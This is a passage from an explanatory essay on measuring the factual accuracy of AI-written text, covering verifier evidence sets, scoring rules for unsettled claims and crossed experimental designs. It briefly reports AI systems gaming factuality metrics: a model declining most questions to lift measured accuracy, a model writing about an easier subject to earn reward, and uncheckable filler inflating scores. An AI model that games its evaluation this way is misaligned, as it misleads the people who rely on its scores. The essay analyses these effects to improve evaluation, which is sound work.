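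LLMpedia's larger loss suggests memorisation. The most-edited Wikipedia articles cover famous subjects, which probably appeared many times in gpt-5-mini's training data. The model wrote shorter articles, which may have favoured the best-known facts, the ones Wikipedia is most likely to contain. Its support rate was only 68.4% on a random sample of subjects with a Wikipedia article. LLMpedia can therefore share many of Wikipedia's facts but not its wording, and cosine similarity would not detect this.

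Blocking Wikipedia doesn't fully remove its influence either. The approved websites include the New World Encyclopedia, which adapts many of its articles from Wikipedia.

Grokipedia also seems to make more real errors. Its refuted share is more than twice LLMpedia's in both checks, so mistakes in Wikipedia are unlikely to be the whole reason. *LLMpedia* shows one Grokipedia article that confuses a politician with a basketball player and another that blends three people called Martin Schmidt, and argues that Grokipedia introduces such mix-ups while following Wikipedia's wording. But refuted claims account for only about one point of the 6.9-point gap, while "insufficient" claims account for 5.8. Some of those may be false too.

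Missing sources probably explain more of the gap than errors do, because refuted claims account for so little of it. Either way, the comparison doesn't refute the inflation account, because neither system was clearly independent of Wikipedia. One appears to have borrowed its text, and the other had probably learned its facts. A better test would use only Grokipedia and compare claims in sentences that closely match Wikipedia with claims in the added material. Wikipedia should support almost all the claims in the matching sentences, including any that repeat its mistakes. *LLMpedia* has released its articles and verdicts, so other researchers could begin this test without generating new text.

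## What evidence should the verifier be given?

The choice of evidence set depends on the question. A hospital that wants summaries to stick to patient records needs different evidence from a publisher that wants to know whether a biography is true. Most evaluations give the verifier one of the following:

- the generator's exact input, to test whether the text sticks to what the generator received
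- the cited pages, to test whether the citations support the text
- everything the generator retrieved, to test whether it had any basis for a claim
- an independent collection, to estimate how many claims are true
- the generator's sources and independent ones together, to settle as many claims as possible

### The generator's exact input

For a summary, the natural evidence is the text that the summariser received. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to other requests, such as answering questions about a document or rewriting it. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to rely on the document alone. Three language models judge the response against the whole prompt. A response counts as inaccurate if it makes even one unsupported claim or evades the request. For example, a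 model fails if a user asks why a company's revenue fell and it replies only that the company faced challenges.

Coverage is close to 1 for a generator that follows the instruction, because the verifier reads everything the generator used. True claims from any other source fail by design. Jacovi and colleagues bar outside knowledge even when it conflicts with the document, so a model that corrected the encyclopedia's misprint about the Kivi footbridge would fail. False support is high whenever the generator's errors come from the document.

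A faithfulness score is a poor substitute for a test of truth, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports the two separately. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the newer Gemini 3 Pro at sticking to documents (74.2% to 69.0%), but Gemini 3 Pro scored higher at answering factual questions using a search engine (83.8% to 63.9%).

This evidence is the easiest to supply, since nobody has to search for anything, but the verifier can still misread it. Jacovi and colleagues tested their three judges on about 400 responses that people had labelled. Even with its best prompt, each judge accepted between 32% and 56% of the responses that contained something ungrounded. The current version of the benchmark keeps the test prompts but uses better judges.

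### The cited pages

To check citations, the verifier needs only the pages that the text cites. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 reports from each of four commercial research agents. A language model judged whether each cited page supported its claim fully, partly or not at all. The model judged each page separately, so a claim that draws half its content from each of two pages might not get full support from either.

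When the verifier sees only the pages the generator cites, coverage depends on how thoroughly the generator cites. Coverage can be near zero if the generator draws on many sources but cites few of them. False support comes from errors in the cited pages, which the verifier can't check against anything else.

Scores also depend heavily on how claims without a citation are treated. Fan and colleagues leave them out because they score only claims paired with a source. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) seem to count them as failures in *Wiki Live Challenge*. They report that an open-source agent running on GPT-4.1 scored only 7.3% for support from its references, and they attribute this to how rarely it cited anything. Only 2.9% of its statements conflicted with the pages it did cite.

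Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, instead look for a citation elsewhere in the report. Writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence, so a language model finds the earlier sentences that an uncited claim depends on. The claim then inherits their citations. For a sentence $s_i$, the verifier checks the pages in

$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k),$$

where $C(s_i)$ is the set of pages that the sentence itself cites and $R(s_i)$ is the set of earlier sentences it depends on.

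In their example, a report states that a type of solar cell has passed 45% efficiency in laboratories, and cites a source. The next sentence attributes the gain to layering different materials, and a later paragraph adds that the cells will need less land. Neither claim has a citation, so the verifier checks both against the source for the 45% figure. A final sentence states that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane. This doesn't depend on any earlier claim, so the pipeline classifies it as having no source and doesn't check it against external evidence.

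If the model fails to link a claim to the right page, the claim can lose its only source, even though the report cites that source a paragraph earlier. Han and colleagues argue that wrong links do little harm because the inherited page must still support the claim, but this reasoning applies to links to irrelevant pages, not to missed links.

Tracing citations raises coverage for reports that cite sources, but not for reports a model wrote from memory. On *DEER*'s ten-point scale for information integrity, GPT-5.2 scored 2.1 with reasoning alone and 5.6 when it could also search the web. Search probably made its reports more accurate, but it also gave the model real pages to cite, and both raise the score.

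The main costs are fetching pages and reading them. Han and colleagues spent roughly $0.50 to $1.00 per report, which included assessing its writing. In their tests of the verifier, checking 1,000 claims one at a time cost $12.84. Checking them in batches of up to 20 from the same page cost $3.46 and was more accurate. Giving the verifier only the relevant parts of each page cut the cost to $0.95 but lowered its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 91.6 to 87.3.

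### Everything the generator retrieved

A claim can fail a citation check because the generator cited the wrong page or because it had no basis for the claim. To tell these apart, the verifier needs the pages that the generator read but didn't cite for that claim.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this by checking statements against all the sources that a system lists. It builds one table of which sources each statement cites and another of which sources support it. The tables distinguish misplaced citations, where a statement is supported only by sources it doesn't cite, from the more serious problem of statements that no listed source supports. The study found large shares of unsupported statements in both generative search engines and research agents, and citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.

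A list of sources can leave out much of what a system read. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Perplexity's research agent had reference support of only 28.3%, possibly because it cites only part of what it retrieves, as Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest. Anyone with its full retrieval log could test that explanation.

Coverage and false support are both at least as high as with the cited pages alone, since the log includes those pages. A research agent may open a hundred pages and reject many of them as unreliable, but if one of the rejected pages contains the same error as the report, the verifier will find support for that error. To limit false support, the log can record which passages the generator kept in its working notes as well as which pages it opened.

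The main difficulty is getting access to the logs. Developers can save their own, but outsiders usually see only the finished report and its links. An evaluator who repeats the searches later may get different results, as happened with Reddit Answers. The log also can't contain what the model learned in training, so a true claim from memory may still look unsupported.

### An independent collection

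To estimate how many claims are true, the verifier needs evidence that the generator didn't choose. Such evidence usually lowers false support, because an independent page is less likely to repeat the generator's error, but it often lowers coverage too.

One way to keep coverage high is to choose questions that can be answered from the collection. For the part of their leaderboard that tests memory, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions whose answers annotators had found on Wikipedia. A wrong answer then can't be blamed on a gap in the evidence. But the test doesn't measure what a model knows beyond Wikipedia, and the method doesn't work for reports in which the model decides what to claim.

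*LLMpedia* had to check articles on whatever subjects gpt-5-mini chose, so it used two separate tiers of evidence: Wikipedia, and its list of 133 websites, which includes encyclopedias, government sites, academic publishers and news organisations. The design includes several safeguards:

- The search used only the subject's name, not the article's claims.
- The web tier blocked Wikipedia, which made the two checks more independent of each other.
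- It also blocked social media, shops, search engines and the AI answer engine Perplexity.
- Sites received a quality score from 0 to 100, and the pipeline opened full pages only from sites with at least 60.
- It read up to three pages per subject, taking the highest-scoring sites first, and discarded paywalls and pages with almost no text.

These rules are less strict than they appear. Unknown sites ending in .org, .edu or .gov get a default score of 70, which is above the threshold. *LLMpedia* describes Wikipedia's mirrors as blocked, but its published list of blocked reference sites includes only domains run by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. A copy of Wikipedia at another .org address could therefore get through unless the search excluded it. The pipeline also used the search engine's snippet when a site refused to serve the full page, so some verdicts may rest on a line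 or two of text.

The results for a random sample of 1,000 articles show what the web tier gained and lost.

| | Wikipedia | Web tier |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects with usable evidence | 567 | 779 |
| Supported claims | 68.4% | 56.5% |
| Refuted claims | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Insufficient | 30.5% | 42.8% |

The web tier had evidence on many more subjects but settled a smaller share of the claims about them. The two columns cover different subjects, so part of the drop may come from the harder subjects that only the web tier included. Three pages found by name may also contain less detail than a full encyclopedia article. Even the web tier had nothing usable for 28.2% of the subjects missing from Wikipedia, and *LLMpedia* warns that leaving out subjects without usable evidence favours well-documented ones.

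*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the verifier much more freedom. Its agent extracts statements from a report, both cited and uncited, searches the web for each one and labels it right, wrong or unknown. It can take up to 30 steps. This should raise coverage well above that of a fixed set of pages, but the evidence is not necessarily independent, because the agent can find the same pages the generator used and accept the same errors.

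Comparing this method with a citation check gives different impressions of the same companies' research agents.

| Research agent | Citations that fully support their claim (Fan and colleagues) | Statements labelled right after a web search (*DeepResearchEval*) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 76.2% |
| Qwen | 69% | 72.4% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 58.9% |
| Gemini | 55% | 76.6% |

Gemini ranks last when the verifier reads only the cited pages and first when the verifier does its own search. Gemini's claims may often be true but poorly cited. *Wiki Live Challenge* also found weaker reference support for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for the OpenAI and Qwen agents. But the two columns come from different tasks, verifiers and possibly versions of the agents, so the comparison can't prove this explanation.

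Open-ended search is expensive. *DeepResearchEval* covers 900 reports with an average of about 56 statements each, roughly 50,000 in total, and lists cost among its limitations as an obstacle to wider use. The agent's verdicts are also far from certain. They matched those of human experts on 73% of 80 statements. A human expert with help from GPT-5.2 later rechecked 20 of the disagreements and sided with the agent in 70% of them, so some of the disagreement came from people searching less thoroughly than the agent.

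### Combined evidence and separate verdicts

Combining the generator's sources with independent ones gives the highest coverage, since either can support a claim. On SciNews, for example, adding web evidence to the source document restored the human writers' lead. But combining them also increases false support, because the combined set includes every error the generator copied from its own sources.

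The table below extends the earlier invented example of shared and separate evidence, in which 90% of claims are true. Its assumptions are that the two kinds of evidence succeed and fail independently, and that separate evidence contradicts half of the false claims and none of the true ones.

| Evidence and rule | Coverage | False support | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's sources only | 0.98 | 0.60 | 94.2% |
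| Independent sources only | 0.80 | 0.02 | 72.2% |
| Support from either is enough | 0.996 | 0.608 | 95.7% |
| Support from either, unless an independent source contradicts the claim | 0.996 | 0.308 | 92.7% |

Counting a claim as supported when either the generator's source or an independent source supports it overestimates the true score of 90% the most. Rejecting claims that an independent source contradicts, even if the generator's source supports them, halves the number of false claims counted as supported and brings the score closer to 90%. In practice, the independent source will sometimes be wrong and cause a true claim to be rejected, so a person may need to review claims on which the sources conflict.

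Combining evidence also hides bad citations unless the verifier gives more than one verdict. For example, the 1968 date for the Kivi footbridge is correct, but the obituary cited for it doesn't give the date. If the verifier also has the town's records and returns one verdict on all the evidence, it counts the claim as supported, and the verdict doesn't show that the citation is bad.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) solves this by giving each claim it checks two verdicts, one on its citation and one on its truth. The verifier first opens the cited pages and bases the citation verdict only on them. It then runs a limited search if it needs more evidence, and can use everything it has found to judge whether the claim is true. The instructions forbid using extra sources to "repair" the citation verdict, which stays frozen during the search. For the bridge, the citation verdict would be "insufficient"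 and the truth verdict "supported".

In one of their cases, a Gemini report on removing alcohol from wine described a device called a spinning cone column, gave its operating temperatures and cited a study. The study was about a different technology, GoLo, which has no moving parts and runs under other conditions. The citation therefore fails, but that doesn't establish whether the temperatures are wrong for a spinning cone column, a question that a separate truth verdict leaves open.

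A verifier may not follow the rules in its prompt. *CompareDR* instructs its verifier not to treat a page it couldn't open as a contradiction, yet a later audit found that inaccessible sources had sometimes lowered scores. The method checks only claims that could change a report's grade, so its verdicts don't measure the support rate for the whole report. Even so, verification used at least 108 million tokens for 360 reports, an average of at least 300,000 per report.

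*Wiki Live Challenge* scores each article separately against the two kinds of evidence. Research agents write articles on 100 subjects for which Wikipedia has a recent "Good Article", a label that editors award after a review. One score is the share of the agent's statements that its references support. The other is a form of recall, the share of the Wikipedia article's facts that the agent's article contains, so a true statement that Wikipedia lacks doesn't lower it.

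| Research agent | Wikipedia facts included | Statements supported by references | Statements in conflict with Wikipedia | Statements in conflict with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.8% | 41.7% | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Perplexity | 29.2% | 28.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.8% | 67.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 21.0% | 67.6% | 10.5% | 3.1% |

LangChain with GPT-5 had the best reference support of all the agents but included fewer of Wikipedia's facts than the other three agents here. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference. Every agent for which both conflict rates are available contradicted Wikipedia more often than it contradicted its own references. Some of the statements that conflict with Wikipedia may faithfully repeat a source that disagrees with it, and the rates don't show which is right. Wang, Xu and colleagues treat reference support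 as a supplementary measure because paywalls and hidden search steps affect it.

### What the generator should hand over

A verifier can check the generator's sources properly only if it can find what the generator read. At minimum, it needs the web address, which identifies the page and its publisher. But the page may change or disappear, so the generator should also save a copy of each page when it reads it, with the date and time. *LLMpedia* ran its checks between January and March 2026 and notes that a later version of the evidence may support or contradict a claim that had no support then. *Wiki Live Challenge* avoids some of this drift by collecting all its Wikipedia pages on 15 December 2025 and the agents' articles over the following few days.

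A source's publication date matters as well as its date of access. One task in *CompareDR* allowed only research from before May 2024. A report relied on a study of female caregivers that its reference list dated "2024", and the verifier had to check the journal's records to find that the study came out on 27 September, after the cutoff. A full date in the reference would have made that check unnecessary.

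The third item is the exact passage that supports the claim. Without it, the verifier has to find one sentence in what may be a 200-page document, and may return "insufficient" because it looked in the wrong place. The quotation should come with the surrounding paragraph or table row, since a sentence can be misread without the conditions stated around it. *CompareDR* does something similar for the report it is scoring, where each verification request must quote the exact words and the program attaches the full paragraph or row.

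Saved copies take up storage and raise legal questions. Publishers may forbid redistribution of their pages, and patient records must stay private. In those cases, the evaluator can keep the copies in a restricted archive and publish only the addresses, dates and short quotations.

### Why handed-over evidence needs a separate check

Evidence chosen by the generator may be misleading even if every quotation is accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that seven pages give 1968 as the year the Kivi footbridge opened and three give 1969. If the generator passes on only one of the three, the verifier sees a clear source for 1969 and no sign of a dispute. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the generator stopped searching after the first page.

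Selection matters even more on disputed subjects. Venkit and colleagues found that research agents often gave one-sided answers to debate questions. A citation check wouldn't detect this, because each statement in such an answer can have a good source.

The verifier should first confirm that the quotation appears in the saved copy of the page and that the copy matches the live page or a public archive. Otherwise, a generator could invent both the quotation and the page. The verifier should then read the surrounding text for conditions or corrections that the generator left out. It should also look for the fact in sources that the generator didn't supply, using a query that omits the disputed detail, such as "Kivi footbridge opening date" rather than "Kivi footbridge opened 1969". If several pages agree, it should check whether they all copied the same original.

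These steps take time, so an evaluator with a small budget can apply the last one to a random sample of claims. A random sample gives a better estimate of accuracy than a selection of suspicious-looking claims, because copied errors often look well sourced.

### Matching the evidence to the purpose

| Purpose of the evaluation | Evidence set for the verifier |
|---|---|
| Test whether a summary or answer sticks to a document | The generator's full prompt, including the document |
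| Test whether readers can rely on the citations | The cited pages, including pages cited earlier for the same point |
| Find out whether an unsupported claim was invented or only badly cited | Saved copies of everything the generator retrieved |
| Estimate how many claims are true | A vetted independent collection, searched without the generator's wording or links |
| Check a text that draws on private or obscure sources | The sources handed over by the generator, plus independent ones, with separate verdicts for each |
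| Decide whether a report is ready to publish | The cited pages for a citation verdict, then all available evidence for a truth verdict |

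## How should claims the verifier cannot settle be scored?

Even a well-chosen evidence set leaves some claims unsettled. On subjects that have a Wikipedia article, *LLMpedia*'s verifier marked 68.4% of gpt-5-mini's claims as supported, 1.2% as refuted and 30.5% as insufficient. The published score therefore depends heavily on how the evaluator counts the claims marked insufficient.

That group is large partly because the verifier's instructions include the rule "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence", so the verifier shouldn't treat a claim as refuted just because a source doesn't mention it.

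### Four rules applied to the same verdicts

An evaluator can count unsettled claims as failures, leave them out, give them partial credit or report them separately.

Counting claims the verifier cannot settle as failures gives 68.4%, the ordinary support rate. FActScore, VeriScore and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which introduced FactGRPO, all score them this way.

Excluding claims the verifier cannot settle gives a precision of 68.4 / (68.4 + 1.2), or 98.3%. *LLMpedia* reports 97.1% because it averages the precision of individual articles, so an article with two settled claims counts as much as one with ten.

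*Nomad* gives partial credit when it scores the reports its agents write.

| Result of *Nomad*'s citation check | Credit |
|---|---|
| A cited source fully supports the claim | 1.0 |
| A cited source partly supports it | 0.5 |
| The claim has no citation | 0.3 |
| The claim has citations, but the pipeline can't retrieve their content | 0.25 |
| The pipeline reads the sources and finds no support | 0 |

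If each insufficient claim received a credit of 0.25, *LLMpedia*'s verdicts would come to 76.0%. The 0.25 is from *Nomad*, but the definition is different, since *Nomad* gives no credit to a claim when the cited page opens and doesn't mention it. *FactBench* (2024) also uses partial weighting, but for errors. Its hallucination score counts an undecidable statement as a fraction of an unsupported one, partly because the statement may be accurate even if a web search can't confirm it.

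The fourth rule reports the three shares separately, as Haque and colleagues do for financial reports. *Attribute or Abstain* (Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed, 2026) combines two of the rules in a benchmark of questions about African companies. It excludes claims with unreachable pages when calculating precision and reports the unreachable rate alongside the precision score.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite of the first rule. Its fact-checkers are told to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and true otherwise, even when the case is ambiguous. Applying this rule to *LLMpedia*'s verdicts would give a score of about 99%.

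Read as an estimate of accuracy, each single score contains a guess about how many of the unsettled claims are true.

| Treatment of unsettled claims | Score | Share of unsettled claims assumed true |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 68.4% | 0% |
| Give a credit of 0.25 | 76.0% | 25% |
| Leave out | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Count as true unless contradicted | about 99% | 100% |
| Report separately | None | No assumption |

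Leaving out the claims the verifier cannot settle gives the right accuracy only if those claims are true as often as the ones it can settle.

### Bounds on the true share

An evaluator who doesn't want to guess can calculate the lowest and highest possible accuracy. Let $N$ be the number of claims, of which $n_s$ are supported, $n_r$ refuted and $n_u$ insufficient, and let $q$ be the unknown share of insufficient claims that are true. If every supported claim is true and every refuted claim is false, the true share is

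$$p = \frac{n_s + q\,n_u}{N}.$$

Since $q$ must lie between 0 and 1,

$$\frac{n_s}{N} \le p \le \frac{n_s + n_u}{N}.$$

For *LLMpedia*, the share of claims that are true therefore lies between about 68% and 99%. The width of this range is the insufficient share, 30.5 points. Checking more articles in the same way wouldn't narrow it, because a larger sample reduces only sampling error.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran used such worst-case bounds in 1953 for surveys in which some people didn't answer, but gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful. Manski later applied the idea to causal questions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the usual alternative, assuming that the missing answers resemble the observed ones. This produces a single figure, but one that may be much less credible. An evaluator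 that leaves out unsettled claims makes the same assumption.

Wide bounds can still be informative. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) collected language models' answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Professional annotators found 929 of the claims in these answers supported and 250 refuted, and could not settle the other 559. The share of true claims is between 53% and 86%. This range is about as wide as *LLMpedia*'s, but here at least one claim in seven is false. Leaving out the unsettled claims would put the share of true claims at 79%.

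Bounds also show when a ranking depends on an assumption. *LLMpedia* compared encyclopedias written by different models, using a sample of subjects from each. Wikipedia supported 78.6% of gpt-5-mini's claims and 64.5% of Llama-3.3-70B's, a gap of 14 points. On settled claims alone, the gap was under 4 points (97.8% against 94.1%). The bounds are roughly 79% to 98% for gpt-5-mini and 65% to 96% for Llama. gpt-5-mini comes first under either rule, but its lead isn't certain because the bounds overlap.

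### Why settled claims cannot stand in for unsettled ones

Obscure claims may be harder to check and more often wrong. In this invented example, the verifier settles 90% of well-documented claims but only 25% of obscure ones, and its "supported" and "refuted" verdicts are always correct.

| | Well-documented claims | Obscure claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| True | 570 | 280 | 850 |
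| Supported | 513 | 70 | 583 |
| Refuted | 27 | 30 | 57 |
| Insufficient | 60 | 300 | 360 |
| Precision on settled claims | 95% | 70% | 91% |

Obscure claims make up 40% of the claims in the text but only 16% of those the verifier settles. Leaving out the unsettled claims therefore gives an accuracy of 91%, when the true figure is 85%. Counting them as failures gives 58%, which is much further off.

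The example treats true and false claims alike within each column, but evidence often confirms a true claim more readily than it contradicts a false one. If $c$ is coverage, $r$ is the probability that the evidence contradicts a false claim, and false support is zero, the precision on settled claims is

$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)r}.$$

This equals $p$ only when $c$ and $r$ are equal, and it overstates $p$ when $r$ is smaller than $c$. At the 27% rate of counter-evidence from Glockner and colleagues' study, 4.4% of *LLMpedia*'s claims would be false, compared with an estimate of 1.7% from the settled claims alone.

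Several studies have found that some kinds of claim are much easier to settle than others. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes that AI scribes wrote about medical consultations. A verification panel confirmed 32.2% of suspected dose errors but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, which, unlike dose errors, depend on a judgement about what the note should have contained. In the Japanese data, annotators could not settle 54% of the claims that were irrelevant to the question, compared with 30% of those that answered it. All but two of the benchmark's 1,913 claims had at least one candidate page, so empty searches don't explain the difference.

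The unsettled claims of different systems can also differ in quality. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) audited research systems on a fixed budget, which left 198 records unverifiable. OpenAI's gpt-6-astra then searched more widely and reassessed all of them. Claims that had departed from their evidence are labeled "drifted".

| | XCIENTIST | Comparison systems |
|---|---|---|
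| Initially unverifiable | 26 | 172 |
| Supported after the wider search | 22 | 113 |
| Drifted | 1 | 34 |
| Still unverifiable | 3 | 25 |

The evidence supports 85% to 96% of XCIENTIST's initially unverifiable records and 66% to 80% of the others', depending on how the records still open are resolved. No fixed partial credit could be right for both. A model made these judgements, so they aren't final, but the difference is large.

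Leaving out unsettled claims is easier to defend when they are unsettled for reasons unrelated to their truth. Google's agent in Haque and colleagues' study scored 69.6% and 45.0% in the two report formats, but would have scored 80.1% and 79.4% if claims with unusable links had been left out. The closeness of the second pair of scores suggests that the links failed for technical reasons and that the agent was about equally reliable in both formats. This argument wouldn't work for a system that invents its links.

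### What each rule rewards

Leaving unsettled claims out of the score rewards assertions that nobody can check. Suppose a biography of Marta Ilves contains eight supported claims and two refuted ones, for a score of 80%. If the generator replaces the two errors with remarks about how warmly her colleagues remembered her, the score rises to 100%, although the text still contains only eight supported claims. The *NewsBench* rule has a more severe form of this weakness because it counts each uncheckable claim as a success.

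Amatya and colleagues found a similar effect with refusals. KnowRL's published accuracy measure excludes questions that the model declines. On 500 questions, training raised the score from 2.00% to 5.71%, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. After training, the model declined 93% of the questions. In another test, FAITH's precision was 10.1% when answers with no checkable claims scored zero, and 78.1% when those answers were excluded.

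If unsettled claims count as false, a true fact from an archive earns no more than an invention, so a generator does best by repeating what is easy to find. The FactGRPO model did this when it wrote about the Shaolin Temple instead of a humorist. The factual part of its reward was 0.84, and the relevance part could add at most 0.1. Each method that wrote at length included supported but irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of its biographies. Some of those methods used other rewards, so FactGRPO's reward can't be the only cause.

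*Nomad*'s partial credit could encourage a generator to hide weak citations. An uncited claim scores 0.3, while a claim whose cited page doesn't support it scores zero. If partial support is ignored, removing a citation raises the expected score whenever the chance that it supports the claim is below 30%. A dead or invented link also scores higher than a real page that fails the check. *Nomad* argues that a missing citation or an unavailable page deserves some credit because it doesn't directly contradict the claim, but the same is true of a page that doesn't mention the claim, which scores zero. These scores are meant for evaluating finished reports, so the problem would arise mainly if a developer used them to train or tune a system.

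Separate reporting avoids these incentives only if readers look at more than one number. A leaderboard sorted by precision on settled claims would bring back the first problem. Gibba and colleagues guard against this by also measuring the share of answerable questions that a system answers with a supported value. Two simple systems both had 98% precision, but one answered 78% of the answerable questions about named companies and the other answered 63%.

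Evaluators should therefore publish the counts of supported, refuted and insufficient claims, and list unreachable sources separately. Readers can then apply any of the rules. The labels need to be consistent, though. Gibba and colleagues counted connection errors and refused requests as unreachable, but five of the 30 failed claims they examined cited a page that had returned a "not found" error, and those five lowered precision.

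### How a human audit narrows the bounds

The bounds above assume that the verifier reads its evidence correctly. Amatya and colleagues tested this for VeriScore with 300 claims, half of which it had accepted and half rejected. Two of the researchers labelled the claims independently, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They read the prompt, the claim, the surrounding sentences and up to ten web search results, and could not use their own knowledge or search for more evidence. For biographies, they also judged the claim separately against Wikipedia passages.

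For web evidence, the two annotators gave the same label to 203 claims. Of these, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The wrong rejections came from misreading rather than missing sources, because the annotators found support for those claims in the search results they were given. A rejection counted as correct if the results didn't settle the claim.

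An evaluator can use such figures to correct a score. Suppose VeriScore accepts 600 claims and rejects 400. The evidence then supports 97% of the accepted claims, or 582, and 35% of the rejected ones, or 140. The corrected count is 722, so the support rate rises from 60% to 72.2%. This estimates how many claims the evidence supports, and some of the other 278 may still be true.

The correction is less precise than it looks. The published percentages imply that only about 80 of the 203 claims were rejections, so sampling error alone could put the corrected count anywhere from roughly 680 to 760. The 203 also exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably harder. Unlike ordinary text, the sample contained equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant claims, so a careful correction would reweight them.

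The correction also applies only to the evidence used in the audit. When the verifier read Wikipedia passages, the annotators confirmed 76% of its acceptances and 78% of its rejections. With those rates, the same 600 acceptances and 400 rejections would give 456 + 88 = 544 supported claims, so the correction would lower the score instead of raising it.

A second automatic verifier is cheaper than a human audit but can't replace one. Goyal and colleagues found that 31.1% of the claims from Reddit Answers were rejected by at least one of their two verifiers, but only 8.7% were rejected by both. The true share of claims that should be rejected may lie outside this range, since both verifiers can make the same mistake. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) therefore relies on outside calibration, using a validated minimum for a judge's accuracy on true and false cases to bound the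 true rate.

Disagreement between verifiers is still useful for choosing which claims people should check. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that a verifier had accepted and found five errors, including a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. Three of the errors were among the 11 claims that a second judge had disputed (27.3%), and two were among the 89 chosen at random (2.2%). With so few errors, the first rate is very uncertain. Weighting each group by its share of all accepted claims gave an overall error rate of 3.2%. The unweighted rate of 5% would have been too high because disputed claims were overrepresented in the sample.

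To find out how many unsupported claims are true, people need to check a random sample of them against wider evidence. In the illustration, suppose they check 100 of the 278 claims that remain unsupported after the correction, and find 50 true, 30 false and 20 unsettled. Between 50% and 70% of the 278 are then true. If the 722 supported claims are also true, the total is between 861 and 917, or 86% to 92% of all 1,000 claims. A sample of 100 adds nearly three percentage points of uncertainty at each end, and the uncertainty in the 722 adds more.

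## How can an experiment separate access to sources from accuracy?

An audit can narrow the range for how many of a generator's claims are true. To compare two generators fairly, an evaluator also needs to know how much of the gap between them comes from their sources. An experiment can measure this by scoring every generator's text against every generator's sources, which is called a crossed design.

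Each generator writes its texts once, a program extracts the claims once, and the same verifier judges the same list of claims against each evidence set. In this invented example, generators A and B write about the same subjects, A from corpus 1 and B from corpus 2.

| Evidence set | A's support rate | B's support rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | A by 0.28 |
| Corpus 2 | 0.60 | 0.88 | B by 0.28 |
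| Mean of the two | 0.75 | 0.75 | None |
| Both corpora combined | 0.92 | 0.90 | A by 0.02 |

An evaluator with only corpus 1 would think A far better, and one with only corpus 2 would think the same of B. The own-source advantage is the average amount that a generator gains from being checked against its own corpus:

$$\frac{(A_1 - A_2) + (B_2 - B_1)}{2} = \frac{0.30 + 0.26}{2} = 0.28.$$

Averaging the two differences cancels anything that makes one corpus easier for both generators. If a better search program raised both generators' scores on corpus 2 by 0.05, A's difference would shrink by 0.05, B's would grow by 0.05, and the average would stay at 0.28. A study should still report both differences, because an average of 0.28 could mean that A gains 0.56 and B gains nothing.

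The combined scores show where the advantage comes from. If the combined corpora support a claim exactly when at least one corpus does, each generator's claims divide as follows.

| Evidence that supports the claim, per 100 claims | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Both corpora | 58 | 60 |
| Only the generator's own corpus | 32 | 28 |
| Only the other corpus | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 8 | 10 |

### What the crossed design assumes

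The combined scores still count errors copied from a corpus as supported claims. Suppose five of A's 32 claims that only corpus 1 supports repeat errors in that corpus, and one of B's 28 that only corpus 2 supports does the same. A then has 87 claims that are both true and supported, and B has 89, so B now ranks above A. Checking a sample of those 32 and 28 claims against a third, independent source would reveal such errors.

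The evaluator also has to know which sources each generator used. That is easy for systems confined to a document collection, but a model writing from memory has no corpus of its own. The corpora must be reasonably separate, since a copy of corpus 1 inside corpus 2 would hide most of the advantage. The search also has to work equally well for both generators' claims. If B copies its source's wording and A paraphrases, a word-matching search will favour B on its own corpus, and this will look like an effect of better access.

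The design can't show how A would have done with B's sources. Testing that requires each generator to write from each corpus and the verifier to check all four sets of texts against both corpora, which gives eight scores instead of four. The science-news and biography comparisons described earlier kept the texts fixed and changed the evidence, but didn't give each generator its own corpus.

### Re-judging a sample of unsupported claims

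A check that takes less work starts from an ordinary evaluation. Suppose the verifier has checked 1,000 of A's claims against corpus 2 and found no support for 400. The evaluator draws 100 of the 400 at random, adds the relevant passages from A's sources and runs the verifier again. If it now finds support for 80, access accounts for about 80% of the shortfall. The estimated score with both sources is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.92, plus or minus about three percentage points, which matches the crossed design.

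This check needs a control because a verifier sometimes changes its verdict when asked the same question twice, and re-judging only unsupported claims can only raise the score. The evaluator can re-judge the same 100 claims with irrelevant passages of similar length. If five become supported, A's sources probably explain about 75 of the 80 changes. The evaluator should also re-judge a sample of supported claims, both with A's sources and with irrelevant passages, since A's sources may contradict some of them.

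### Planting known true and false claims

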